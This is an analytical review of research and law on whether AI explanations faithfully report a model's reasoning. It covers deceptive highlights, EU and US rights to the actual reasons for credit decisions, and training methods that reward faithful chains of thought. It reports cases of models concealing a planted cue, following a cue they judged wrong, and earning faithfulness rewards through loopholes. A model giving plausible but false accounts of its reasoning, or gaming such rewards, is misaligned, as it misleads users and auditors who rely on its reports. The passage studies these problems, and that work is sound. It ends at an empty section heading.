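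The result that fits the theory least well comes from LSAT questions. Fok and Weld list explanations of these questions as not enabling verification, but in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, people who read a language model's explanations of such questions got 72.5% right and outperformed the AI. Another group read explanations that human experts had written for the experiment in Fok and Weld's table, and got only 55.5% right. Each group had 20 people and nobody worked without the AI, so the experiment can't establish complementary performance.

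Fok and Weld could reply that the language model's explanations let people verify the answers and the experts' explanations didn't. That may be true, and it fits their view that verification depends on the explanation as well as the task. But if researchers decide whether an explanation allows verification only after seeing whether it helped, no result could count against the theory.

Fok and Weld's table lists heatmaps as not letting people verify what an image shows. But *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) found that heatmaps improved the performance of factory workers looking for defective products and radiologists looking for lung lesions. It describes the heatmaps as letting people verify the AI's prediction. A worker can confirm a highlighted scratch by looking at it, but a lack of highlights doesn't show that the product is sound.

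### Acting on an argument

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) apply a similar standard to all research that tries to explain how AI models work. They would judge it by whether it enables concrete decisions and interventions outside the field. Herrewijnen and colleagues extend this proposal to self-explanations, arguing that people should treat them as arguments to evaluate, not as faithful accounts of the model's reasoning. A medical model, for instance, could present the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor.

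In the same paper, they write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". They present usefulness for action as a complement to faithfulness, not a substitute for it. The opinion paper doesn't test either claim experimentally.

Herrewijnen and colleagues' claim that every unfaithful explanation is unsafe conflicts, as worded, with the claim that treating explanations as arguments removes some of the danger. The first claim is too broad, because a reader who has checked an argument and found it sound can act on it safely wherever it came from. For example, Claude doesn't add by carrying the 1, but someone who has worked through the sum that way can safely rely on the answer, 95.

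One could defend the warning against unfaithful explanations by pointing out that readers seldom check everything. Suppose a model diagnoses a heart attack and lists three supporting findings. The doctor confirms all three, but that doesn't verify the diagnosis, because the model left out a normal blood test that points the other way. A faithful explanation might not protect her either, since it would also leave out the blood test if the model hadn't used it to make the diagnosis.

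She lacks the evidence on the other side, which Herrewijnen and colleagues' own medical proposal would provide. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who read arguments on both sides accepted fewer wrong answers than those who read only arguments in favour. A different model wrote these arguments, so they weren't reports of how the answering model had reached its answers.

The warning against unfaithful explanations is right when people use them as reports of how the model reasoned. If a doctor accepts a diagnosis because the explanation attributes it to the lungs, but the model actually relied on the scanner tag, her reason for trusting the diagnosis is false. An unfaithful explanation can still be good enough if the warning applies only to reports, and explanations used as arguments are sound and can be checked.

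An argument for a decision is difficult to separate in practice from a report of how the model reached it, because one sentence can be both. "I based this on the shadow in the left lung" directs a radiologist to a shadow she can examine herself. A patient who reads the same sentence can't assess the shadow, so he can only trust that the sentence describes what the model did. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that models should give only arguments, not final decisions. The model would then make no decision that it could explain unfaithfully, but the patient would still need someone who could judge the arguments.

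## What people lose when an explanation misstates the model's reasoning

Fok and Weld's defence of unfaithful explanations applies to a reader who wants to get one isolated decision right. An explanation that helps with this can still fail people who want something else. A regular user wants to learn when the system makes mistakes, a refused applicant wants to challenge the refusal, and an auditor wants to find faults in the system. Most people would also object to a company deceiving them, even if the deception did them no other harm.

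### Learning when the system errs

Someone who uses a system every day can learn from its explanations which answers to double-check. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, invent an example of how a misstated explanation interferes with this learning. A reviewer calls a film about the history of Iran interesting and is disappointed only that it is so short. A model wrongly classifies the review as negative and highlights the word "disappointed". In fact, the model relied on "Iran" and would have classified the review as positive if the film had been about Hawaii.

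Suppose this model classifies 1,000 reviews and gets 60 wrong. Forty of the reviews mention Iran, and the model gets 20 of those wrong. The other 40 mistakes are spread evenly across the remaining 960 reviews. An editor with time to recheck 40 reviews would find 20 mistakes if she knew to check the ones that mention Iran. If she believed the highlight and instead rechecked 40 reviews that contain "disappointed" but don't mention Iran, she would find about two.

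Researchers had regarded the kind of system in this example as faithful by design. One part, the selector, highlights some of the review's words, and another, the predictor, classifies the review from those words alone. But the selector reads the whole review. If its developers trained it to highlight the words that people would highlight, it can classify the review as negative because of "Iran" and then pass the predictor "disappointed", which sounds like a more acceptable reason.

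Jacovi and Goldberg also tested whether highlights could carry hidden information. They gave another model only the positions of the highlights in a set of film reviews. It predicted the classification correctly 69% of the time for one system and 54% for another, compared with 50% for guessing. They caution that this shows only that the design doesn't prevent the predictors from using the positions, not that they did use them.

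A false explanation would do no harm here if it happened to predict the model's mistakes well. The editor could also learn about those mistakes from the model's record, without a faithful explanation, but only if she finds out which classifications were wrong and thinks of sorting them by country, which a highlight on "disappointed" gives her no reason to do.

### Contesting a refused loan

To change the decision, a refused borrower has to persuade someone else that it was wrong. Suppose a lender gives applicants points for their income, their debts and the age of their car, and requires 60 for a loan. One applicant gets 52 because the lender's records list her two-year-old car as twelve years old, so she gets 8 points for it instead of 17. With the correct age, she would have scored 61 and received the loan.

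If the lender tells a rejected applicant that the age of her car counted against her, she can send in the registration papers. If it blames her debts instead, she will probably find that more sensible, but she will have no reason to mention the car. She may spend a year paying off debts before she applies again. That might do her some good, and a lender could even defend the explanation as sound financial advice, but she has lost a loan she qualified for.

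A loan officer who reviews an application again using the same records and the same misstated explanation will probably repeat the original mistake. The applicant could argue that she will repay, and she may need a fresh decision more than she needs the model's reasons. A second review would make up for the misstatement if the officer checked everything independently.

A fresh decision also can't show whether the original refusal was lawful, because that depends on what the system used. Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020), in *Deceptive AI Explanations*, point out that companies can have a reason to hide what their systems used. For example, private health information may help an insurer estimate an applicant's costs even where the law forbids using it.

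### What the law requires

European law gives people a right to the actual reasons. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) judgment concerned a mobile phone company that refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month, based on a credit agency's automated assessment. The agency told CK that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data about her, and the score it sent her showed very good credit. The Vienna court that referred the case saw clear signs that this information was false, because the actual assessment had found her unable to pay even the €10.

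The Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK could demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. It reasoned that people can't properly contest an automated decision unless they understand what led to it. The explanation also had to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough. If the agency had given her a score that differed from the actual one, it had to explain how it arrived at the actual score.

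The law therefore requires an explanation that is both faithful and intelligible. The court suggested that one way to provide this is to tell the person how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. For the borrower with the wrong car record, the explanation could be one sentence saying that she would have got the loan with a newer car.

An expert in the case had wanted CK to receive much more, including the formula and a list of scores the agency had calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that she could check the explanation herself. The Vienna court asked whether the law entitled her to enough information to do this, but the answer it received contains no such requirement. An agency that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. CK might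 therefore have to rely on an official to find out whether her explanation was true.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation from organisations that use high-risk AI systems, which include most systems that score people's credit. Anyone seriously affected by a decision based on such a system can ask what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. The Act was originally due to apply to these systems from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment had moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or, for some systems, 2 August 2028. The December 2027 date applies to credit scoring, so Article 86 may have little practical effect on lenders before then.

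American law has long required lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, or to tell applicants that they can ask for them. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* explains that, under Regulation B, a lender can't simply tell an applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score. *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official comments on the rule from the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender can't leave out any principal reason. It must disclose "age of automobile", for instance, even if the applicant can't see what her car has to do with repaying a loan.

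These rules require faithfulness more than usefulness. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without telling her whether she had lived at her address too briefly. The CFPB does consider usefulness when it advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help.

It also allows more than one way of choosing the principal reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed or for all applicants. The table shows this for the borrower with the wrong car record, using invented averages.

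| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 23 | 30 |
| Debts | 24 | 24 | 26 |
| Age of car | 8 | 14 | 15 |
| **Total** | **52** | **61** | **71** |

Compared with people who just passed, the applicant lost the most points on her car (6), then her income (3). Compared with all applicants, she lost the most on her income (10), then her car (7). Both lists are true, because the "main reason" depends on whom the lender compares her with. A notice that listed only her debts would be false under either comparison.

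The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) dealt with lenders that use complex algorithms. A second circular, in 2023, warned lenders not to pick the closest reason for a credit denial from a sample checklist if it didn't reflect the real one, as ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB issues guidance on notifying applicants of credit denials when using AI* (2023) reported. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025.

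The withdrawal removed the regulator's explanation of the duty, but the duty remained in Regulation B. The trade press article *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (National Mortgage Professional) reports that the CFPB again told lenders, in a new circular of 5 May 2026, that they must give specific and accurate reasons when they use machine learning.

The regulator also amended Regulation B in April 2026. According to National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, the core changes include an end to liability under the regulation for neutral practices that happen to disadvantage a protected group. Lenders still can't treat people differently because of their race or sex, or deliberately use a neutral factor as a stand-in for either. Someone who suspects this now has to show more about the lender's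 reasons, so a false statement of those reasons harms her more.

### Finding faults in the system

Developers and auditors use explanations to decide what to repair. Jacovi and Goldberg describe how highlights can help a developer sort a model's mistakes into those where it relied on the wrong part of the text and those where it relied on the right part but drew the wrong conclusion. Each kind needs a different repair. A developer who saw "disappointed" highlighted in the film review might add training examples in which disappointed reviewers still like the film, but the model would go on marking down films about Iran.

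Misleading explanations can also persuade people that an unfair system doesn't need fixing. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) cites an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which 47 law students came to trust an unfair model for bail decisions more. Schneider and colleagues say that the model used prohibited information such as race and gender, and that the explanations were meant to hide this.

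One might reply that a good auditor wouldn't rely on the explanations but would test the model directly by changing one factor at a time. Schneider and colleagues prove that this can expose an omission. If two applications differ only in the applicant's gender and the model decides them differently, gender made a difference, and an explanation that gives it no weight in either case has left out a factor that mattered.

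But the auditor has to know what to change. If a lender uses 50 yes-or-no factors, she needs 50 tests for each application to try them one at a time, and another 1,225 to try them in pairs. A long text or an image has no fixed list of factors. A faithful explanation would show her what to test first, while a misleading one leads her to test the wrong things. Kühn and Birk accepted this when they defended reconstructed explanations for a system's users but not for its developers.

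### Arguments presented as reports

An explanation such as "I based this on the shadow in the left lung" argues for a diagnosis and also reports how the model reached it. If the model never used the shadow, that report is false. "The shadow in the left lung suggests pneumonia" is only an argument, so it can be honest even if the model reached the diagnosis another way.

Jacovi and Goldberg draw a similar distinction for highlights. A reader may take highlighted text as a summary the model made before deciding, which would contain everything the decision rested on, or as evidence the model selected afterwards to support the decision. They propose a system whose highlights fit the second reading. It classifies the whole text, selects a passage, and then checks that the passage alone produces the same classification. This check guarantees that the passage is enough for the model to reach the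 same decision, but other parts of the text may also have influenced the original one.

People explain things for several purposes, including to teach, to assign blame and to persuade, so an explanation meant to persuade may be presented as a report of how a decision was made. Someone who asks an AI for an explanation usually wants to understand the decision, not to be talked into it, so a system designed to convince serves a different purpose. Jacovi and Goldberg liken a true account of a wrong decision to an innocent mistake, and a convincing false account to a lie. They conclude that pursuing plausibility in AI explanations is an ethical issue. A language model may not be capable of lying, but a developer who knowingly trains it to write convincing false accounts is responsible for what readers come to believe.

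A patient who agrees to treatment because he thinks that the model examined his lungs would have good reason to object if he learned that it hadn't, even if the diagnosis turned out to be right. The deception can seem trivial when the subject is arithmetic. Someone who wrongly believes that Claude carries the 1 still gets the correct sum. Wick observed that human experts also reconstruct their reasoning when they explain it, and few people feel cheated by a friend's tidy account of how they did some arithmetic. This is a reasonable defence of Claude's explanation of the sum, but a weaker defence of misleading the patient.

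A developer could label each explanation as reasons for the answer rather than a record of how the model reached it. This might remove the deception, as long as readers notice the label and remember it. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* argues that people assume by default that an AI's explanation is true to its decision process, so readers would have to overcome a strong habit. That would be especially hard when the explanation begins "I concluded this because". Rewriting that sentence as an argument for the answer would probably be more effective than adding a label.

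Researchers could test labels by giving two groups the same explanation, labeling it for only one, and asking both what would make the model change its answer. If the label works, people who see it should draw fewer conclusions about the model from the explanation. They may still be persuaded of the answer just as often, because the argument is still one-sided.

A label wouldn't help the refused borrower, even if everyone understood it, because an honest argument that people with large debts often default still wouldn't tell her about the mistake in her car record. She needs a report of why she was refused, and the law entitles her to one.

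### Simplifying without misleading

Every explanation short enough to read leaves things out, so faithfulness can't require a complete account. Physicists also simplify, often treating gas molecules as points that have no volume and don't attract each other. No real gas is like this, but the simplification still helps people understand how pressure, volume and temperature are related. In *True Enough* (2017), the philosopher Catherine Elgin calls such useful departures from the truth "felicitous falsehoods". She argues that they can contribute to understanding because they highlight features they share with the real thing.

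Will Fleisher applies this idea to AI in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022). Many explanation methods approximate a complicated model with a simpler one and explain the simpler one. Critics object that this produces only rationalisations, since the two models work differently. Fleisher replies that scientists' idealised models also misrepresent their subjects yet provide real understanding of them, so a difference in how the two models work isn't enough to discredit the explanation.

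The reply justifies only simplifications that keep what mattered to the result, and replacing "Iran" with "disappointed" removes what mattered.

Omissions are harder to judge than substitutions. A workable test is whether the omission gives the reader a false expectation about what the model would do that could affect how she acts. Suppose the lender tells the refused borrower about her income but not about her car, which also affected the decision. She will wrongly expect a newer car to make no difference, so she won't know to correct an error in the lender's record of her car.

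Suppose the score also varies by up to 1 point with the time of day at which people apply. An explanation that leaves this out does the borrower no harm, because 1 more point would only have raised her score from 52 to 53. But it could mislead an auditor who reviews 100,000 applications, since some of those applicants will have missed the threshold by a single point. A 1-point penalty for being a woman wouldn't have changed the borrower's result either, but she would expect the lender to score men and women alike, and she could have complained if she had known that it didn't.

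The test also applies to the explanations in Zaman and Srivastava's experiments that left out the professor's opinion. Such an explanation is misleading, not just incomplete, for a reader who would have trusted the answer less had she known about that opinion.

Applying the test requires evidence about readers as well as the model, because readers' expectations depend on what they think the explanation covers. Someone who knows that a notice lists only the principal reasons won't assume those were the only factors. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge a grey area where one person might call an explanation deceptive and another might call it simplified.

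### Whether people can detect deception

Schneider and colleagues tested how well people notice one kind of deception. They trained a model to classify film reviews as positive or negative and used a standard technique to highlight the words that supported each classification. For some reviews, they reversed the model's classification and highlighted the words that supported the false one. They recruited 200 people and kept 140 after removing those who answered too quickly or gave the same answer every time. Each person saw 25 reviews and rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the classification was correct.

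People rated the model's actual classifications 3.74 on average and the reversed ones 3.58. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.008) but very small, even though participants could have read the whole review and judged it for themselves. The model's 87% accuracy may have narrowed the gap slightly, because reversing a wrong classification makes it right.

The experiment shows that people often fail to notice a false answer when the highlights support it. It doesn't test whether they notice a false reason for a true answer, such as when a patient gets a correct diagnosis with a wrong explanation. The false reason is probably harder to detect, because checking the answer won't reveal the mistake.

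Software detected deceptive explanations more reliably when the deception was large. Schneider and colleagues altered explanations by hiding certain words or distorting how important each word appeared, then trained detectors on examples labelled as truthful or deceptive. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The detectors rarely exceeded 60% on the slightest alterations but exceeded 90% on large ones.

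Labelled examples are hard to get, so the researchers also developed a method that doesn't need them. They trained 35 models to imitate the suspect model's decisions, then compared the imitations' explanations with the suspect model's. If the suspect model's explanations were unusually far from the rest, they were probably deceptive. The method detected omitted words well, and it reliably caught distorted explanations once the importance of each word was off by up to 80%. It requires many of the suspect model's decisions, and it works best when the investigator can guess roughly how that model is built.

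Some deception can't be detected from decisions and explanations alone. If a system always calls cats dogs and dogs cats, and always gives matching explanations, someone who doesn't know what a cat is will find nothing inconsistent. A person who sees only one decision about herself, as CK did, is in an even worse position because she has nothing to compare it with. Schneider and colleagues recommend laws that give auditors access to the models, so they can compare a company's explanations with what its model does.

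## Training models to give faithful explanations

Auditors can catch some misleading explanations once a system is in use, and developers can try to prevent them in training. Because developers have no record of the model's true reasoning, they have to reward the model for doing well on a test of faithfulness, such as the cue test or the simulatability test. This may teach the model to explain itself faithfully or only to pass the test.

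### Counterfactual Simulation Training

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, turned the simulatability test into a training method. It rewards a chain of thought for passing that test, with another language model, the simulator, as the reader. (Shu and colleagues' simulator predicted people's decisions, but this one predicts a model's answers.) The method has five steps:

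1. Build pairs of inputs. In the cue-based version, the first input is a question with a cue, and the second is the same question without it.
2. Run the model on both inputs.
3. Show the simulator the first input with the model's chain of thought and answer, and ask it to predict the model's answer to the second. Count the chain of thought as faithful if the prediction is right.
4. Have an untrained copy of the model rewrite each unfaithful chain of thought, keeping the same answer, until the simulator predicts correctly. Give up after ten attempts.
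5. Train the model on the faithful and unfaithful examples, then repeat from step 2, for up to six rounds.

Suppose a model answers B to a question, but switches to A when the input mentions that a professor favours A. If its chain of thought only gives reasons for A, the simulator will probably predict A without the professor's view too, which is wrong. If the chain of thought says that the model would have chosen B but is deferring to the professor, the simulator will correctly predict B. If the chain of thought says the model is deferring when it would have chosen A anyway, the simulator will wrongly expect the answer to change once the professor's view is removed.

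The score for a chain of thought is

F(with) = 1 if g(x, r, y, x′) = y′, and 0 otherwise

Here x is the first input, r and y are the model's chain of thought and answer, x′ is the second input, y′ is the model's answer to it, and g is the simulator's prediction. Hase and Potts also score the simulator without the chain of thought, as in the simulatability test, which gives F(without).

If F(with) − F(without) is 1, the chain of thought helped the simulator, and if it is −1, the chain of thought misled it. These examples get a weight R of 5 in training. For each pair of a faithful and an unfaithful chain of thought, training reduces

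loss = −R log p(faithful) − 0.4R log(1 − p(unfaithful))

where p is the probability that the model writes that chain of thought and its answer. The loss falls as the faithful text becomes more likely and the unfaithful text less likely.

### What the training achieved

Hase and Potts measured success on the cue-based pairs with a score called the G-mean:

G-mean = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers recognised)

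A model that always attributed its answer to the cue would get 100% on the first share and 0% on the second, for a G-mean of 0. Training raised the G-mean of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b by about 35 points on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and by 31 to 48 points on four other datasets. On one of these, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator detected 12% of the influenced answers before training and 87% afterwards. It wrongly flagged fewer than 3% of the others.

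The improvement carried over to cues the model had not seen in training, such as a user who got the answer from a Ouija board. It also carried over to new subjects. A smaller model trained on MMLU improved by 47 points on medical board exam questions. Asking for faithfulness in the prompt worked less well than training. The best prompt, which described the test, raised another model's G-mean by 11 points, while training raised it by 36.

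The rewriting step accounts for much of the method's speed. Hase and Potts compared it with reinforcement learning alone, in which the model writes eight chains of thought for each question and learns from the scores. With rewriting, the G-mean reached 78% in two hours, while reinforcement learning alone took more than ten. Rewriting also did better on unfamiliar cues (81% against about 67%). It left the average chain of thought at about the same length, whereas reinforcement learning alone lengthened it from 137 words to 187, a drawback for people who already find these texts too long.

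The method helped far less with generic pairs, in which a language model writes a related question, for instance by changing "most" to "least". The simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points, and not at all on MMLU. On two of the four datasets, the gain came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict, not from its chain of thought becoming more informative.

Another of Hase and Potts's experiments suggests why. They moved the cue to the second input, so the model had to explain how a cue would affect it without having seen the cue. Its explanation might address a note marking the correct answer when the second input actually quoted a professor. Generic questions pose the same problem because they can change almost anything about the input. A doctor's next patient can differ from the last one in just as many ways, so the generic result may be the better guide to what she would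 gain.

The method also failed on cues against an answer, such as a note marking an option as incorrect. The model's G-mean rose only from 53% to 57% on these cues, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% on cues in favour of an answer. Hase and Potts had trained the model on the same four cues that they tested. It learned the training questions perfectly but still did poorly on new ones, which they describe as a failure to generalise. They point to earlier evidence that language models handle negation badly, which may be the reason.

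### Admitting a cue without ignoring it

Counterfactual Simulation Training teaches a model to acknowledge that a cue influenced its answer, but not to resist the cue. In one example, gpt-oss-120b had to answer how the Sun's pull on Mars would change if the Sun were twice as massive. The pull would double, but a planted note marked "four times as much" as correct. Before training, the model asserted that the marked answer was correct. After training, it worked out that the pull would double, wrote that the note seemed physically wrong, and chose "four times as much" anyway.

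Someone who reads this chain of thought can reject the answer and give the right one. But the model also wrote that it must not show the note, and its final output was only the letter A, so a person who sees only the output misses the admission. Young also found this gap between models' thinking text and their answers.

The repair by Ferreira and colleagues had nearly the opposite effect, since it mainly made the model less likely to use the cue. Which result a developer should want depends on the cue. If the law forbids an insurer to use health records, disclosing that the model used them helps an auditor but doesn't make the decision lawful. If the cue is a scanner tag that carries real information, a model that keeps using it and reports doing so may be preferable.

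The reward can also make a model more likely to follow cues. A chain of thought can only help the simulator if the simulator would have been wrong without it, which usually happens when the cue has changed the model's answer. These examples carry the highest weight, and in them the model both follows the cue and acknowledges it. With a weight of 5, Hase and Potts report that large enough models followed cues about as often as before, but a higher weight can make them follow cues more.

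The confessions also may not describe how the model reached its answer. For influenced answers, the rewriting instructions require an explanation that argues strongly for the answer the model gives without the cue, then announces a change of mind because of the cue. The reader correctly learns that the cue made the difference, but the cue might have shaped the model's reading of the question from the start. Because the model writes this text before it answers, training could also have changed how it reasons, so that it now really does work out one answer and then defer to the cue. The simulator would predict the right answer in either case, so the simulatability score can't distinguish these possibilities.

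Training usually lowered the models' accuracy on the questions themselves by 1 or 2 percentage points, and Hase and Potts expect that an added reward for correct answers would prevent this. In a separate check on science and engineering questions, accuracy went from 90.2% to 90.1%. Every reader in these experiments was a language model, so nobody measured whether the trained explanations improve human decisions.

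### Rewarding a model for mentioning what changed its answer

A developer can also reward a model directly for mentioning an influence, without a simulator. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) inserts a word or sentence into a question and checks whether the model's answer changes and whether its self-explanation mentions the insertion. In one example, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and a model says he wants to be helpful. If the question says that Jordan "secretly" stayed late and the model now says he wants to take credit, a faithful explanation should mention "secretly".

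Let I be 1 if the insertion changed the answer and 0 if it didn't, and let M be 1 if the explanation mentions the insertion and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

r = 1 if M = I, and 0 otherwise

The model gets no reward for mentioning an insertion that did not change its answer, or for leaving out one that did. Cheah and colleagues chose their training questions so that the insertion had changed the answer in exactly half of them, which limits the average reward to 0.5 for a model that always mentions the insertion or never does. The model writes its explanation after the answer, and the reward applies only to the explanation.

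They tested three hypotheses on two small language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B:

- A model can learn to detect which insertions changed its own answers.
- Reinforcement learning can teach it to mention those insertions and leave out the rest.
- What it learns carries over to new datasets and to other kinds of insertion.

To test the first hypothesis, they trained the models on labelled examples to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed the answer. After training, Qwen's replies to new questions from the training datasets correlated with the truth at 0.55 for random words and 0.59 for opinions such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". On new datasets, the correlations were only about 0.12 and 0.13. The results for Llama are hard to interpret because the paper's text and table disagree. When asked to explain their answers, the models still tended not to mention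 the insertions that had changed those answers.

Reinforcement learning changed the explanations. The table shows the correlation between I and M before and after training. A model that mentioned 80% of the insertions that mattered and 20% of those that didn't would have a correlation of 0.6.

| Insertion | Model | Familiar datasets | New datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | Llama | 0.05 → 0.54 | −0.07 → 0.07 |
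| Random word | Qwen | 0.21 → 0.40 | 0.07 → 0.09 |
| Opinion | Llama | 0.04 → 0.66 | 0.01 → 0.25 |
| Opinion | Qwen | 0.06 → 0.61 | 0.05 → 0.69 |

The second hypothesis held on familiar datasets. On new datasets, training with opinions worked well for Qwen and partly for Llama, while training with random words hardly worked at all. These results don't support Cheah and colleagues' claim that generalisation across datasets is consistent.

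The difference may arise because the opinions always favoured a wrong answer. When the model's answer matches the teacher's, the opinion probably influenced it, since the model would seldom have chosen that answer otherwise. The rule "mention the opinion if it matches my answer" would therefore earn a high reward and work on any dataset, without any insight into the model's own reasoning. This rule, which has no equivalent for random words, would produce faithful explanations when the opinion had changed the answer, but false ones when the model would have agreed with the teacher anyway.

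Training on one kind of insertion transferred little to the other. Cheah and colleagues write that Llama reached 0.178 on opinions after training on random words, and they suggest that it may have learned a general rule about disclosure. But their table gives 0.057 for that case and 0.178 for the reverse, training on opinions and testing on random words. Qwen showed no such gain in the reverse direction.

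### Mentions that explain nothing

An explanation can also earn the reward by mentioning the inserted word without explaining its effect. In one example, Remy is in a hurry to give directions, and Llama has to say what he will want to do next. Without an insertion, Llama answers that he will give directions in an organised fashion. The experimenters change this option to "in an tutorially organized fashion", and Llama switches to "make sure the directions were accurate". After training, it explains that Remy will be concise, without worrying about whether the directions are accurate or organised "in a tutorially fashion". This explanation earns the full reward because it contains the inserted word, but it doesn't say that the word made any difference, and it argues against the answer Llama chose.

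Cheah and colleagues looked for two other ways the models might exploit the reward. They found no sign that the models copied large parts of the question to make sure they included the right word. The explanations did get shorter, especially when they didn't mention the insertion, perhaps because a shorter explanation is less likely to mention it by mistake. Shorter explanations may also leave out context that a person needs.

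Another weakness is that the influence labels came from the model as it was before training. Training may change which insertions sway the model, so it may be rewarded for mentioning a word that no longer affects its decision. Cheah and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain could come from the model's decisions shifting to match the old labels. They didn't measure how training affected answer accuracy, what people thought of the explanations, or whether the explanations helped anyone make better decisions.

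The labels stay valid if one model explains another that doesn't change. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu et al., 2026) trains language models to explain why a reward model prefers one response to another. The explainer names a feature, such as a certain way of writing, that the preferred response shows more strongly. The paper tests this explanation by adding the feature to the other response and removing it from the preferred one. The explanation passes if the first edit raises the reward model's score and the second lowers it, and training makes explanations that pass more likely.

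Across three reward models, this raised the share of named features that passed both checks from 25–40% to 38–48%, but more than half still failed at least one. Training the explainer doesn't change the reward model, so it can't reduce its accuracy, but the result is no longer a self-explanation. The main comparison by He and colleagues measures how well the explanations fit the reward model's scores, not whether they help people decide.

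### A faithfulness reward that brought no gain

The methods so far reward explanations that identify an influence on the answer. Another approach is to reward a model for actually using its chain of thought. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, tried this with an assistant that follows a group conversation and must decide at each point whether to speak or stay silent. Only about 13% of the moments call for speaking. They trained Qwen3-8B with the reward

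r = C × (1 + 0.3D)

where C is 1 if the decision is correct and 0 if it isn't. D is 1 if the model decides differently when the experimenters cut its reasoning short, and 0 if it doesn't. A correct decision therefore earns 1, or 1.3 if it seems to depend on the reasoning.

The faithfulness bonus did not measurably improve decisions. Mendi and Bent scored decisions by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to speaking and staying silent. The untrained model scored 0.536, and a model rewarded only for correct decisions scored 0.520. Models trained with two versions of the bonus scored 0.549 and 0.500. These differences are within the variation between training runs.

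To test whether the models relied more on their reasoning, Mendi and Bent had to separate the effect of the reasoning's content from the effect of having any reasoning text at all. Without reasoning text, this model behaves very differently and speaks at almost every opportunity. Cutting its reasoning in half changed 27.7% of its decisions, while replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. Much of the effect therefore came from disrupting the reasoning format, so the 27.7% alone doesn't show that the model depends strongly on its reasoning. The 12.6-percentage-point difference estimates how much the content of the first half mattered.

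After training with the faithfulness reward, this difference was 8.0, 11.0 and 6.3 points in three separate runs, no larger than before training. With only the reward for correct decisions, it was 4.6, −7.0 and 11.0 points. A researcher who ran each method once could have concluded that either reward was better.

Mendi and Bent's explanation is that a model can earn the bonus by depending on the presence of reasoning text and not on its content. Suppose 87 of 100 moments call for silence. A model that stays silent whenever its reasoning is complete, and speaks whenever it is cut short, would be right 87 times and get the bonus each time. Its average reward would be

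0.87 × 1.3 ≈ 1.13

It would earn this whatever its reasoning text contained. A model that reasoned soundly and made all 100 decisions correctly, but had enough reasons for each before the cut, would average only 1, so the reward would favour the model with meaningless reasoning.

This shows that the reward has a loophole, but not that the trained models used it. The training may have had little effect. The algorithm learns from differences in reward between eight attempts at the same decision, and in the original set-up all eight earned the same reward in about 15 cases out of 16. Mendi and Bent increased the variety of attempts in a further run, which gave the model much more to learn from, but its decisions still didn't improve.

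Even the untrained model seems to have reached its decision late in its reasoning, rather than deciding first and writing a justification afterwards. Mendi and Bent trained simple classifiers to predict the model's decision from its internal activity. Until three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, these did little better than a classifier given only the conversation (an AUC of 0.64 to 0.68, compared with 0.63). By the end, their AUC was 0.98.

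Some of the trained models' explanations looked better, naming the right kind of reason for speaking, such as correcting a factual error, in 47.4% of cases, compared with 37.8% for the untrained model. But an explanation can name the right kind of reason even if that reason didn't lead to the decision. The reasons were also hard to categorize, and two people who labelled the same 120 explanations agreed on only 38.3% of them.

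The versions of the model that gave reasoning were less accurate than one trained to decide without it. When Mendi and Bent trained the same model to decide without reasoning, it scored 0.620 and missed 7.9% of the moments that called for speaking, while the untrained model with reasoning missed 57.9%. A developer might accept lower accuracy if the reasoning helped people catch the assistant's mistakes, but the experiment, in which people only labeled the explanations, didn't test this.

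Mendi and Bent propose basing future rewards on comparisons that control for content. For example, a model could earn a bonus only if its own reasoning supports its decision better than filler of the same length does. The model that stays silent whenever its reasoning is complete would then lose its advantage, because it would also stay silent after complete filler. Mendi and Bent haven't yet trained a model this way.

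## Rewarding usefulness and faithfulness together

A developer who wants explanations to be both useful and faithful can score each quality separately, but then has to decide how the two scores should shape the explanations. Four designs are possible:

- Add the two scores, giving faithfulness a chosen weight.
- Reward a correct decision only if the explanation also passes a faithfulness test.
- Have the model write two texts, an argument for the reader and a report of its reasoning, and reward each for its own purpose.
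- Collect evidence about what drove the model's answer, turn it into readable text, and check the text against the model before anyone reads it.

### Adding the two scores

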